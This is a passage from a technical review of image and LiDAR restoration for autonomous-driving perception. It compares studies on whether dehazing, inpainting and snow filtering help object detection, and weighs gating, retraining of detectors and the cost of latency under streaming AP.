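Bibi and Kamal conclude that restoration directly improves segmentation. But they give no score for U-Net on restored images, and their results for other networks have no matching scores on degraded images. The fog result gives the denominator of a recovery fraction, 0.123, but not the numerator. Their example images may well show better boundaries, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

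### Better pictures with little better detection

A restorer can also raise image scores substantially while barely changing detection performance. In *REVIVE*, Choudhry and Das (2026) studied cameras that vandals have covered with paint, stickers or mud. They hid 10 to 30% of each of 500 frames from the driving dataset BDD100K behind artificial patches, bands or scattered specks. They compared several ways of filling in the hidden parts and ran the detector YOLOv8l on the results.

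Telea and Navier-Stokes are classical methods that extend colours and lines inward from the edge of a hole. LaMa is a neural network trained to fill large holes. Pixel replacement copies the hidden region from a clean photograph of the same view. A moving car would rarely have such a photograph, so this method serves as an upper limit.

| Input | SSIM | PSNR | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
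| Damaged frame | 0.727 | 20.1 dB | 0.588 | 0.635 |
| Telea | 0.849 | 26.0 dB | 0.607 | 0.622 |
| Navier-Stokes | 0.848 | 26.0 dB | 0.606 | 0.625 |
| LaMa | 0.845 | 26.4 dB | 0.667 | 0.680 |
| Pixel replacement | 0.988 | 52.8 dB | 0.967 | 0.979 |

Telea's method recovered 45% of the lost SSIM but only 5% of the lost recall, and mAP fell slightly. The method produces a smooth patch that resembles the surrounding road or sky. This raises SSIM, but the method cannot reproduce a car that was entirely behind the patch. LaMa's SSIM was slightly lower than Telea's, but it recovered about four times as much recall, which was still less than a fifth of the lost recall.

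Choudhry and Das measured recall against an unusual reference, the detector's own output on the clean frame instead of human labels. Recall therefore shows how closely restoration returns the detector to its normal behaviour, and the clean frame scores 1 by definition. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the clean frame but detects her in the restored one, the correct detection counts as a false alarm.

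They also tested Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, on the 400 frames with large patches or bands, and recall was 0.339. Before restoration, average recall was 0.588 over all 500 damaged frames, but the published averages imply at least 0.70 for these 400, so the generated content cut recall roughly in half. It also led to 566 false detections, compared with 193 in the full set of damaged frames. For a planner, a convincing picture of an empty road where a pedestrian is standing is worse than a visible patch of paint, because the paint shows that the view is blocked.

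Detection counts from a single scene can make restoration look better than it is, because they do not show whether the boxes are in the right places. In one example scene, the clean frame had 14 detections and the frame with scattered specks had 9. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, raised the count to 13, but the published averages imply that recall on such frames was only about 0.16 after filtering, little better than before. For the same scene with a small patch, the frame restored by Stable Diffusion had 17 detections, three more than the clean frame.

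Average confidence is also an unreliable measure. It was higher in the frame with specks (0.696) than in the clean frame (0.626), probably because only the easiest objects were still detectable.

In another experiment, Choudhry and Das shifted the clean photograph before copying pixels from it, as would happen if the car had moved. A shift of 2 pixels lowered recall from 0.967 to 0.802. At 40 pixels, recall was 0.578, slightly worse than with no repair, but SSIM was 0.754, still better than the damaged frame's 0.727. A test that measured only image similarity would therefore have approved the 40-pixel repair.

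Restoration did better on smaller obstructions. The researchers masked clean frames with the outlines of 75 real raindrops and similar marks on windscreens. LaMa raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.700 to 0.836, and Telea's method raised it to 0.828. This is encouraging for the running example's drops on the windscreen, but real drops also bend and blur light, and the restorer would first have to find them.

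### Accurate LiDAR filters and unchanged detection

LiDAR filters have their own component-level score, the share of points they correctly classify as weather or scene. It has the same weakness as PSNR. If a scan has 100,000 scene points and a distant pedestrian returns 20 of them, a filter that deletes all 20 and makes no other mistake still classifies 99.98% of scene points correctly.

*DenoiseCP-Net* (Teufel, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) tested a highly accurate filter in a system where cars share LiDAR data by radio. Each car divides the space around it into small boxes, called voxels, and sends the coordinates of those that contain points. Snow in the air fills extra voxels, and the filter deletes them before the car sends its data. A receiving car combines the shared voxels with its own and runs a detector. The researchers simulated four kinds of weather on OPV2V, a dataset of virtual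 driving scenes, and trained the system separately for each, with and without filtering the shared data.

| Weather | Noise voxels identified | AP, unfiltered | AP, filtered | Voxels left after filtering, relative to clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 99.77% | 80.82 | 80.86 | 92% |
| Light fog | 99.98% | 66.85 | 67.12 | 76% |
| Snow | 99.73% | 61.29 | 61.29 | 79% |
| Dense fog | 99.87% | 33.98 | 33.11 | 46% |

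In clear weather, AP was 83.05. Snow lowered it by almost 22 points, and a filter that found 99.73% of the snow voxels recovered none of that loss. In dense fog, the recovery fraction was about −2%. There the filter also deleted nearly 3% of the voxels that belonged to the scene, which may have lowered AP, but a difference of 0.87 points could equally come from random variation in training.

Judging by the last column of the table, which is calculated from the amount of data sent, the main reason is probably that a filter can remove false points but cannot restore missing ones. When a snowflake creates a false point, the LiDAR usually also loses a point on the car behind it. The simulation reproduces this by moving some points to the position of a flake and deleting others. In dense fog, fewer than half of the usual voxels remain after filtering.

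The experiment's design also made a gain less likely. The receiving car's own voxels kept their noise in every version of the test. The detector had trained on the same weather, so it had probably learned to ignore most of the false points. It also used the same early layers as the filter, which would help it separate snow from cars even when the shared data was unfiltered. The result suggests that filtering the shared data adds little for a detector trained this way. In snow, however, the filter reduced the data sent by 23.6%, which alone may justify using it.

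When half of the other cars filtered their data and half did not, AP in snow was 57.59, almost 4 points lower than when all of them filtered or none did. Inconsistent input may reduce the detector's accuracy, or training runs may vary by that much. Repeated runs would help determine which explanation is right. If the variation is that large, the differences between the filtered and unfiltered columns mean very little.

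*TripleMixer* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested a filter on real snow. On WADS, the winter recordings from Michigan, 96.4% of the points it labelled as snow were snow, and it found 93.9% of all snow points. Older filters are far less precise. About 30% of the points one widely used filter removed were not falling snow, nor were 83% of those removed by the simplest filter, radius outlier removal.

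The filter improved overall segmentation only slightly. Three networks classified the points of each scan with and without the filter, which raised their mIoU by 1.29, 1.63 and 1.08 percentage points. All three stayed below 25%. Scores for some classes changed much more, in both directions. SalsaNext's score for cars rose from 46.0 to 50.2, but its score for settled snow fell from 29.9 to 20.2, possibly because the filter also removed snow on the ground.

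Zhao and colleagues point out that the networks could not identify persons at all before filtering and improved markedly afterwards. SalsaNext's score for persons rose from 0.00 to 0.93%, and another network reached 0.06%. For practical purposes, the networks were still missing the people. These are segmentation scores, so they do not measure how many pedestrians a detector would find.

### Why the studies disagree

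The recovery fractions in these studies range from slightly below zero to 76%. The table lists the main results, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Study | Degradation | Detector | Clean | Degraded | Restored | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Synthetic, mostly single | Trained on clean images | 57.4 | 28.4 | 50.4 | 76% |
| Yan and colleagues | Synthetic, up to four at once | Not retrained | 54 | 10 | 25 | 34% |
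| Choudhry and Das, with LaMa | Artificial patches and specks | Not retrained | 100 | 63.5 | 68.0 | 12% |
| Teufel and colleagues, snow | Simulated | Trained on the same weather | 83.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, real images | Real | Trained on clean images | unknown | 37.2 | 41.7 | unknown |
| Jiang and colleagues | Real rain | Training not stated | unknown | 30.4 | 34.7 | unknown |

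Differences in detector training probably explain part of the spread in recovery fractions. The largest fraction came from a detector that had never trained on bad weather, and the smallest from one that had trained on the test weather. The snow-filter results of Yang and Bos fit this pattern, with little gain for the fine-tuned detectors. But these studies differ in many other ways, including the sensor. None of them tests a single restorer in every cell of the comparison, which is the only way to measure the effect of training directly.

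The detector also wasn't trained for vandalized cameras, so training can't explain the poor results there. Those results depend on how much of the scene the damaged image still contains. A restorer can amplify faint contrast in fog, but it has no signal to work with where a sticker blocks the view or a LiDAR return is lost.

Severity has a similar effect within one kind of weather. A pedestrian might differ from her background by 30 grey levels in clear air, with sensor noise of 2 levels. At the three fog levels from the previous section, her contrast in the camera image falls to about 20, 14 and 3 levels. A detector may find her in the lightest fog without help, which leaves restoration little to improve. In the densest fog, a haze remover brings the contrast back to 30 but raises the noise to about 22, so she may still be impossible to detect. Restoration helps most somewhere between these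 extremes, so the average improvement a study reports depends heavily on how many of its test images fall there.

The measured gain also depends on where the test images come from. With the same detector, CoRE-UIR's gain was nearly five times as large on images from its own simulator as on real ones. Testing on rain from a second simulator is a useful compromise because the engineer can still calculate a recovery fraction. A sharp fall in that fraction from the first simulator to the second would suggest that the module has overfitted to the first simulator's rain.

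## Choosing between restoring, retraining and leaving the input alone

In the invented comparison for the rain remover, restoration added 18 points of AP with a frozen detector but only 4 with retrained detectors. The rain remover is worth keeping on these figures if the detector can't be changed. If the detector can be retrained, the engineer has to decide whether 4 points justify an extra network that adds latency and can remove a pedestrian from the image.

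| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Restore every frame | Needs no change to the detector | Makes some frames worse |
| Restore selectively | Avoids part of that harm | The check makes mistakes and may be slow |
| Train the restorer with the detector's loss | The detector and its clean-weather results stay the same | Needs labelled images, and may suit only one detector |
| Retrain the detector on degraded images | Often the largest gain, with no added processing | Needs labelled images and a full retest |
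| Drop the restorer | Removes a module, its delay and its errors | Loses any remaining benefit to detectors and human viewers |

An engineer can combine some of these, for example by retraining the detector and then dropping the restorer.

### Adding the detector's loss

Pixel error barely penalizes a restorer for erasing a small pedestrian. Task-driven training adds a penalty for the detector's mistakes:

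L = L_image(v(y), x) + β · L_det(w(v(y)), labels)

Here v is the restorer, w the detector, y the degraded image and x the clean one. The weight β sets the importance of detection.

In each training step, the restorer processes a degraded image and the detector runs on the result. The training software compares the restored image with the clean one to compute the first loss term, and the detections with the labels to compute the second. It then works backwards through the detector to find how a small change in each restored pixel would affect the detection loss, and uses this to calculate how to adjust the restorer's parameters. Only the restorer changes if the detector is frozen, but fully joint training changes both.

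The weight β is hard to choose. If it is too small, the result is an ordinary restorer, and if it is too large, the output may no longer resemble the scene. The two terms can also push a pixel's value in opposite directions, so that their sum produces neither a faithful image nor a correct detection.

### Changing the training targets

Sun, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Image Restoration for Object Detection*, avoid the weight by splitting the problem into two steps. They first alter the clean images that serve as training targets, by calculating how each pixel affects the detection loss and moving it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this while keeping each pixel close to its original value. This is the procedure attackers use to fool detectors, applied here to steer the detector towards the correct answer. They then fine-tune the restorer in the ordinary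 way, with the altered images as its targets. The detector stays frozen, so its results on clean images can't get worse.

When Sun and colleagues applied the procedure directly to 4,322 real hazy photographs, changing each pixel by at most 2 grey levels raised the mAP of the detector YOLOv3 from 42.8 to 78.5. But this experiment used the correct labels of the test images, which a car doesn't have. The table shows what two restorers achieved without those labels.

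| Input to YOLOv3 | mAP, synthetic haze | mAP, real haze |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 66.88 | 42.77 |
| MSBDN, ordinary targets | 77.06 | 43.87 |
| MSBDN, altered targets | 77.66 | 44.10 |
| GridDehaze, ordinary targets | 69.29 | 42.13 |
| GridDehaze, altered targets | 78.36 | 42.62 |

On real haze, the altered targets added only 0.2 and 0.5 points, and GridDehaze still did slightly worse than no restoration. The paper gives no error bars, so gains this small could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues suggest the restorers can't learn the altered pattern accurately enough. This is plausible, because MSBDN's PSNR of 28.5 dB on synthetic haze corresponds to a typical error of almost 10 grey levels, which would easily hide a pattern of 2 grey levels.

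Several later methods also use information from the downstream model. One of them, SR4IR, compares features inside the recognition network, according to *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026). *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) trains restoration and detection together and reports gains of 2.0 to 2.9 mAP points over competing methods on real haze and real darkness.

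### A denoiser trained to preserve lung nodules

In *On the impact of incorporating task-information in learning-based image denoising*, Li, Li and Anastasio (2022) applied the combined loss to simulated low-dose CT scans of the lung, where the task was to decide whether a small image patch contained a nodule. The group's earlier study had found that linear denoisers lose the information needed for detection mainly in their last layers, so the researchers concentrated on those layers.

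A denoiser was first trained on squared pixel error. A single-layer network was then attached as the observer, and the denoiser's last few layers were trained together with it while the earlier layers stayed frozen. The loss for this joint training weighted pixel error by λ and the detection task by 1 − λ.

When nodules could appear anywhere in the lung area, the observer's AUC was 0.575 with the nine-layer ordinary denoiser and 0.550 with the fifteen-layer one, barely better than guessing. The extra training improved detection at every depth, after which depth made no significant difference. With λ at 0.3 and three trainable layers, detection improved substantially while root-mean-square error rose by only about 1%. With λ at 0.01, detection improved further, but the error rose by 57% and the images were visibly blurred.

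The gains depended on the training task. A denoiser trained with every nodule at the centre of the patch did much worse when tested on nodules that could be anywhere. One trained on random positions lost much less performance when tested on central nodules. This suggests training the rain remover on pedestrians of many sizes, positions and distances, even if the requirement covers only those in the car's path.

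### The risk of fitting one detector

A restorer trained with one detector may learn patterns that only this detector responds to. The 2-grey-level changes show how strong such patterns can be. The same patterns might have no effect on a different detector, or even on the next version of the same one. Li and colleagues found that their training also helped other observers, but unevenly. When they trained with the plain single-layer observer, the Hotelling observer stayed well behind unless almost all the weight was on the detection task.

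A restorer that learns to draw whatever makes the detector report a pedestrian also creates a problem for the safety case, because the detector's confidence then partly reflects the restorer's guess. The engineer should test the restored images with a second detector of a different design, check for false pedestrians, and repeat both tests whenever the detector changes.

### Four options compared on distant faces

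*Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several options for recognizing faces in long-range video, where turbulent air bends and blurs the picture, and used three scores to compare them. Verification is the share of genuine matches that the system accepts when it also accepts 0.1% of false ones. The top-20 score is the share of searches that place the right person among the 20 closest matches. The miss rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail when 1% of searches for strangers produce a false match.

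| Method | Verification | Top 20 | Miss rate (lower is better) | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 62.6% | 87.2% | 51.2% | |
| Restore everything | 63.5% | 86.5% | 51.6% | −0.07 points |
| Restore selectively | 63.3% | 86.9% | 49.9% | +0.57 points |
| Joint training | 64.1% | 87.4% | 49.9% | +1.0 point |

Restoring every video improved verification but worsened the other two scores, so the net effect was close to zero. Selective restoration had a lower miss rate than restoring all of the videos or none of them, which is possible because it decides separately for each video. Joint training was best or tied for best on every score.

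The margins are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. Joint training beat no restoration by 1.5 points on verification and 1.3 on the miss rate, but by only 0.2 on the top-20 score. One of the team's internal test sets has 1,689 videos, and in a set that size 0.2 points would be three or four videos. It is also unclear whether the joint-training results include selective restoration. Guo and colleagues describe each method as an addition to the previous one, but elsewhere they compare the same joint-training scores directly with restoring everything.

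Guo and colleagues' "joint" training updates the restorer using the face recognizer's loss. A second term penalizes the restorer for departing from the output of a frozen copy of the original restorer. This copy replaces a clean reference, so the training can use real footage. The second term was essential. Without it, PSNR on simulated test images fell from 31.9 to 15.7 dB, and the miss rate rose from 51.6% to 52.5%. They attribute this to overfitting on limited training data.

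### Deciding before restoration

Selective restoration needs a gate, a check that determines whether to use the restored image. The gate in the face study uses only the original video. One part predicts whether restoration would lower the right person's rank among the matches, and the other estimates whether the video is already good enough. The gate skipped restoration for about 70% of videos. In the internal test set, the right person ranked first both before and after restoration in 63.5% of videos, so those videos did not need restoring.

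That test set also supplied examples for training the gate. The paper doesn't say whether any of these videos were also used for the results in the table. If they were, the reported benefit is probably too high.

In *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025), a small network first classifies the haze as light, medium or heavy, then sends the image to a dehazer of matching complexity. The paper reports gains of up to 13 mAP points on real foggy images, with 20% faster processing.

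A gate's usefulness also depends on how its designers define a good result. *JarvisIR* (Lin, Lin et al., 2025) trains a vision-language model to choose restorers for images taken in bad weather, including driving scenes. For real images, the model's training signal comes from other models that score image quality, so it could choose a cleaner-looking image in which the detector misses a pedestrian.

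### TaskGuard: checking a finished restoration

*TaskGuard* (Pham, 2026) describes a gate that compares the image before and after restoration and predicts whether the change helps a particular detector. The benefit is the fall in detection loss from the degraded image to the restored one. Calculating that loss requires labels, which a car doesn't have while driving, so TaskGuard estimates the benefit in several steps.

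The method runs the detector on the restored image and treats every detection with a confidence above 0.25 as a provisional label. It calculates how a small change in each pixel of the degraded image would affect the detection loss under those labels, then compares these sensitivities with the restorer's changes in each of 64 regions. For example, if brightening a region by one grey level would lower the loss by 0.02, the region scores +0.2 if the restorer brightened it by 10 levels and −0.2 if the restorer darkened it by 10 levels.

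TaskGuard summarizes the regional scores and the loss in 29 numbers. It adds 11 about the detections before and after restoration and three about the size of the change. A linear model turns all 43 into a predicted benefit, and the gate accepts the restored image if the prediction exceeds a threshold. Pham trained the model on 1,050 pairs of noisy and denoised images. He set the threshold to minimize harmful restorations while keeping at least 98% of the average benefit on the training data.

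If the restorer erases a pedestrian, the detector gives that person no provisional label, so the regional scores contain little evidence of the loss. A fall in the number of detections may still reveal it. Pham notes the opposite problem, in which a confident false detection on the restored image corrupts the scores.

He tested the gate on 200 new images with three degradations absent from its training: motion blur, synthetic rain and defocus. Restoring every image raised the detection loss in 21.7% of cases, and the gate cut this to 8.4%. For rain alone, harmful restorations fell from 32.5% to 7.7%. The share of images with more missed objects or a lower F1 score, a more practical measure of harm, fell from 18.3% to 11.6%.

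The gate lowered average detection slightly, from 51.3 AP with every image restored to 50.7, because it also rejected many helpful restorations. Using the gate makes sense only if avoiding harm to individual images is worth a slightly lower average.

On 198 photographs of real rain, the gate accepted eight restorations. AP was 35.8 without restoration, 38.2 with every image restored and 37.7 with the gate. The eight accepted images therefore provided 78% of the gain from full restoration, although the 0.5-point difference between the gate and full restoration could be due to chance. Full restoration caused practical harm in six photographs, too few to measure how well the gate prevents such harm.

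Pham also applied the same gate decisions to a second detector, RT-DETR-L, on noisy images. The gate reduced harmful restorations from 28.5% to 19.8%, a relative reduction of 30%, compared with 44% for the original detector. The correlation between predicted and actual benefit dropped from 0.73 to 0.31. A car maker that changes its detector would need to retest the gate and probably retrain it.

TaskGuard adds 136 ms per image on a workstation graphics card, and it can't save restoration time because it needs the restored image first. The complete pipeline took about 803 ms per image, so this version is far too slow for a 30-frame-per-second camera.

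### When a gate pays for itself

Pham's error rates allow a break-even calculation. For every 1,000 images with unseen degradations, restoration harmed about 217 and helped about 783, counting every unharmed image as helped. The gate rejected 327 restorations, of which 133 were harmful and 194 helpful. Suppose each helpful restoration has benefit g and each harmful one does harm c.

| Policy | Net value per 1,000 images |
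|---|---|
| Never restore | 0 |
| Always restore | 783g − 217c |
| Use the gate | 589g − 84c |

Let g be the benefit of a helpful restoration and c the damage done by a harmful one. The gate is better than always restoring if 133c is greater than 194g, or c is more than about 1.5 times g. It is better than never restoring if c is less than 7 times g. The car should restore every input if c/g is below about 1.5, use the gate if it is between 1.5 and 7, and restore nothing if it is above 7.

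If erasing one pedestrian counts as much as revealing another, c equals g and the gate isn't worth using. The true break-even may be somewhat below 1.5, because the gate tends to reject restorations with small predicted benefits, but it is still above 1, since the gate kept only 93% of the average reduction in detection loss.

The result also depends on how often restoration does harm. Suppose the rain remover harms half of all frames in light drizzle, and the gate still accepts 75% of helpful restorations and 39% of harmful ones. For every 1,000 frames, it would reject 306 harmful restorations and 124 helpful ones. The gate would be better than always restoring if c exceeded 0.4g, including when c and g were equal. An engineer should do the calculation separately for each weather condition, using error rates measured in that condition, and account for the gate's delay.

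### The case for retraining the detector instead

The strongest evidence against restorers comes from detectors trained directly on bad-weather images. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) simulated the same driving scenes in clear air and at three fog densities. They trained one vehicle detector on clear images and tested it with and without three versions of a dehazer. They also trained a separate detector for each fog density, with no dehazer. The detector trained on clear images had an mAP of 69.2 in clear air.

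| Method | Light fog (165 m visibility) | Moderate fog (100 m) | Dense fog (50 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained detector, no dehazer | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| Clear-trained detector, best dehazer | 62.7 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Fog-trained detector, no dehazer | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

The best dehazer recovered between 40% and 50% of the mAP lost to fog. Training the detector on fog recovered all of it in light and moderate fog and 89% in dense fog. Recall in dense fog was 59% with the fog-trained detector and about 44% with the best dehazer. Panwar and colleagues argue that a dehazer can't recover what the fog has erased, while a fog-trained detector learns to use the faint evidence that remains.

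The comparison is biased towards retraining in two ways. Each fog-trained detector was tested at the fog density it had trained on, whereas a real car encounters a changing mixture of densities. No detector was trained on dehazed images, so the comparison omits the best combination of dehazer and detector. The scenes are also simulated and contain no labelled pedestrians.

The face study makes the missing comparison by testing the same restorer before and after the recognizer was trained on low-quality images. For a recognizer trained only on ordinary photographs, restoration raised the top-20 score from 65.1% to 67.2%. Adding low-quality images to the training data raised it to 73.9% without a restorer, and restoration then added only 0.6 points. So retraining helped about four times as much as restoration and removed most of the restorer's benefit.

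Guo and colleagues also added restored copies of the low-quality images to the training data. Verification rose from 32.6% to 35.2% without any restoration at test time, although the top-20 score fell slightly. A car maker could train its detector the same way and leave the restorer out of the car.

For LiDAR, the survey by Dreissig and colleagues had already reported that training with simulated weather did more for robustness than removing noise points.

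Retraining needs labelled images of bad weather, which are expensive to produce by hand. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) instead uses SAM3, a large general-purpose vision model, to label real recordings automatically. The retrained detector found more objects than the original in all four example conditions, including fog and rain. But its largest gain was in direct sunlight, so much of the benefit may have come from better training data in general. Automatic labelling is also particularly risky in bad weather, because if the labelling model misses a pedestrian in fog, the detector learns to treat that pedestrian as background.

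### Reasons to keep a restorer

Some detectors can't be retrained. A supplier may sell the detector without access to its parameters, or a change may require a new safety approval. For these detectors, the frozen-detector results are the relevant ones, and a gain from 27.2 to 43.8 mAP in dense fog is substantial. That gain came from the dark-channel method described earlier, which dates from 2009 and needs no training data. Panwar and colleagues also fine-tuned a modern network on their own fog. Its output had a PSNR at least 10 dB higher, but detection was no better overall.

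Restoration can also help when a small detector is retrained. Dorise and colleagues trained separate copies of a very small detector on clean, degraded and restored satellite images. Under heavy degradation, mAP was 67.3 for the detector trained on degraded images and 72.4 for the one trained on restored images, compared with 75.9 on clean images. Restoration therefore recovered 59% of the loss that remained after training on degraded images. This fits the theory that preprocessing can perform computations that a limited detector can't. The choice of restorer may matter less if the engineer retrains the detector on restored images. The review *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) found that differences between dehazers affected detection much less once the detector had been trained on their output.

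Unfamiliar weather is a weaker reason to use restoration. A restorer might convert a new condition into one the detector knows, but if the restorer wasn't trained on that condition either, it may handle it no better than the detector does. Detectors can also cope with some mismatch. In one of Panwar and colleagues' LiDAR tests, a detector trained only on light fog reached an mAP of 75.5 in dense fog, nearly matching the 76.4 of one trained on dense fog. A method based on a physical property of haze may transfer better than a trained network, but it won't help with other problems, such as mud on the windscreen.

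People may also need to see the images. A radiologist reading a low-dose scan or a remote operator watching a car's camera can't be retrained as easily as a network, and a cleaner picture may be easier to work with, but that benefit needs testing with real viewers. Li and colleagues used only mathematical observers and say studies with human readers are critical. An operator could watch the restored video while the detector works from the raw frames.

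## Counting the time that restoration takes

The AP figures in the last two sections compare each detection with the scene at the moment the camera captured the frame, however long the computation took. On the road, the planner gets the detections only after the computation finishes, and by then the car and everyone around it have moved. A rain remover that raises AP on recorded frames also adds to this delay.

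Latency is different from throughput, which is the number of results per second. Suppose a graphics card processes frames in batches of eight and takes 80 ms per batch, a throughput of 100 frames per second. If the camera takes 30 frames per second, the first frame of each batch waits 233 ms for the eighth, so its result appears 313 ms after it was captured. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, found that many detector implementations are optimised for throughput rather than latency. They saved 21 ms per frame by moving image resizing and scaling from the main processor to the graphics card.

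### The rain remover against the clock

In the running example, the detector takes 20 ms per frame and the rain remover takes 23 ms (both figures are invented). A new frame arrives every 33 ms, so the detector alone finishes each frame before the next one arrives. With the rain remover added, processing takes 43 ms, which is longer than the gap between frames, and the car travels 0.6 m during each computation instead of 0.28 m.

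The pipeline can no longer keep up with the camera. If the software queued every frame, the backlog would grow by almost 10 ms per frame, and after one second the results would be 0.3 s late. The software has to skip frames instead, usually by taking the newest one each time it finishes. That frame may already be up to 33 ms old, and its result then stays in use for 43 ms until the next one replaces it. On average, the planner works with a result that is 81 ms old, compared with 37 ms without the rain remover, so a module that takes 23 ms to run adds 44 ms to the age of the planner's information.

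| Arrangement | Results per second | Average age of the result in use | Distance travelled in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 30 | 37 ms | 0.51 m |
| Both steps in turn, always on the newest frame | 23 | 81 ms | 1.13 m |
| Both steps in turn, on every second frame | 15 | 76 ms | 1.06 m |
| Both steps in parallel, on two processors | 30 | 60 ms | 0.83 m |

Using every second frame gives fresher results on average than always taking the newest one, because each computation then starts on a frame that has just arrived. Li and colleagues found the same effect in their tests, where a scheduler that sometimes left the processor idle improved the results. In this example, however, using every second frame means the pipeline processes only 18 of the 36 frames available for confirming the pedestrian, compared with 28 when it takes the newest frame.

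With two processors, the rain remover can work on one frame while the detector works on the previous one. Each step takes less than 33 ms, so no frames wait or get skipped, and throughput returns to 30 frames per second. Latency stays at 43 ms because each frame still spends 23 ms in the rain remover and then 20 ms in the detector. On a single processor that either network can fully occupy, running them in parallel doesn't prevent waiting or skipped frames, because each frame needs 43 ms of processor time and only 33 ms are available per frame.

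### Streaming AP

Streaming AP puts accuracy and delay into one score. Li and colleagues define it on a recording with frames xᵢ, captured at times tᵢ, and the true boxes yᵢ at those times:

1. The test software releases each frame at its capture time. The pipeline may process it or skip it.
2. Whenever the pipeline finishes, the software stores the boxes ŷⱼ and the finishing time sⱼ.
3. At every frame time tᵢ, the software looks up the latest boxes that were ready, those with the largest j for which sⱼ < tᵢ.
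4. It compares these boxes with yᵢ, the truth at tᵢ, and calculates AP from all the comparisons in the usual way.

When the camera captures a frame 100 ms into a recording, the detector alone has finished the frame from 67 ms, so its boxes are 33 ms out of date. The pipeline that runs restoration and then detection has finished only the frame from 33 ms, so its boxes are 67 ms out of date.

The effect of a restoration delay depends on how far objects move in the image during it. Suppose a pedestrian is 1.7 m tall, 40 m away and 20 by 50 pixels in size. If she walks across the road at 1.5 m/s, she moves 1.5 pixels in one frame interval, and the old box still overlaps the true one by 86%. If the car is also turning at 20 degrees per second, she can shift by about 14 pixels, which reduces the overlap to 19%. With the usual threshold of 50%, a detection that was correct for its own frame then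 counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

Streaming AP checks the boxes only at frame times, so any latency within 33 ms has the same effect on the score. Putting a 12 ms restorer in front of the 20 ms detector would not lower streaming AP, although the planner would get each result 12 ms later. A 14 ms restorer would push the total past 33 ms and make the boxes a whole frame older.

Li and colleagues used a GTX 1080 Ti desktop graphics card to apply the score to 24 videos of city driving recorded at 30 frames per second. Their AP is an average over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

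| Setup | Time per frame | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, ordinary scoring | 701 ms | 38.0 |
| Accurate detector, streaming | 701 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector, streaming | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Best single detector, streaming | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| With better scheduling | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| With forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| With forecasting and a slower, more accurate detector | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The accurate detector lost five-sixths of its AP. The fast one kept pace with the camera but scored no higher, because it worked on images reduced to a fifth of their width and found almost no small or medium-sized objects. Choosing the best detector raised the score to 12.0, and further changes, mainly forecasting, raised it to 17.8. The forecaster estimates each object's velocity as a tracker does, then moves the box to where the object should be by now, which takes under 2 ms. In a simulation with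 unlimited processors, the score rose only to 20.3.

In the last step of the table, which matters most for restoration, a detector that took 93 ms beat one that took 57 ms once a forecaster was compensating for delay. A pipeline that predicts ahead can use slower processing, which might include a restorer.

### Predicting ahead

By 2022, accurate detectors could process a frame within 33 ms on a desktop graphics card, which left a lag of one frame. In *StreamYOLO*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a detector to predict the next frame's boxes from the current and previous frames. On the same driving videos, their base detector had an ordinary AP of 39.3 and a streaming AP of 32.2. Prediction raised the streaming AP to 36.9, and larger images, extra training data and acceleration software raised it to 42.3. *DAMO-StreamNet* (2023) reached 43.3 without the extra data. These networks ran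 on faster hardware than the 2020 test, so the rise from 17.8 isn't due to better methods alone.

A detector that always predicts one frame ahead is wrong when the delay is two frames. *Transtreaming* (2024) therefore estimates the current delay from recent running times and predicts for the moments that match that delay.

Later work extends the idea to other sensors and tasks. In *Bend the Clock*, Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026) studied event cameras, which report changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen instead of taking whole frames. In driving recordings, the true boxes scored 73.0 mAP when they were 33 ms old, compared with the 100 they would score with no delay. Their predictive detector recovered 71% of the accuracy lost to delay and added less than 1 ms of computation. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) applies streaming scores to tracking in huge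 drone images, where loading, cutting up and processing a single frame can take seconds.

The control software can also make up for slow perception. *Beyond Planning* (2026) describes closed-loop driving tests with 0.1 s of latency and fewer perception results per second. When the car held its last command between results, its driving score collapsed at five results per second. The score hardly changed when a fast control step kept updating the command between results.

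### When the gain is worth the delay

Sela, Gog and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments*, split a streaming score into the ordinary score minus the loss during computation. The same split gives a break-even rule for restoration. Let A₀ and A₁ be the ordinary AP without and with the restorer, both in the same weather, and let D(T) be the AP lost to a delay of T. Restoration pays if

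A₁ − A₀ > D(T₁) − D(T₀)

where T₀ and T₁ are the delays without and with it. In words, the AP that the restorer gains has to exceed the AP that its delay costs.

The left side comes from the tests with the detector attached. The best measurements for the right side are in *DaDe* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which slowed down a detector by running up to three models on one graphics card. The detector's streaming AP was 31.7 at a mean delay of 24 ms, 23.0 at 39 ms and 19.2 at 63 ms. AP fell most over the first 15 ms of extra delay, probably because that delay pushed many results past the 33 ms frame interval.

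Speed has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues simulated a car moving twice as fast by dropping every other frame, and their plain detector's score fell from 31.2 to 24.9. This suggests a rough model in which the loss is proportional to the distance the car travels during the delay. The table assumes a loss of 20 AP points per metre and uses the invented gains from the earlier comparison, 18 points with a frozen detector and 4 with retrained ones. The rain remover adds 23 ms, as it would with two processors.

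| | 25 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled in 23 ms | 0.16 m | 0.32 m |
| AP lost to the delay | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Net effect, frozen detector | +14.8 | +11.6 |
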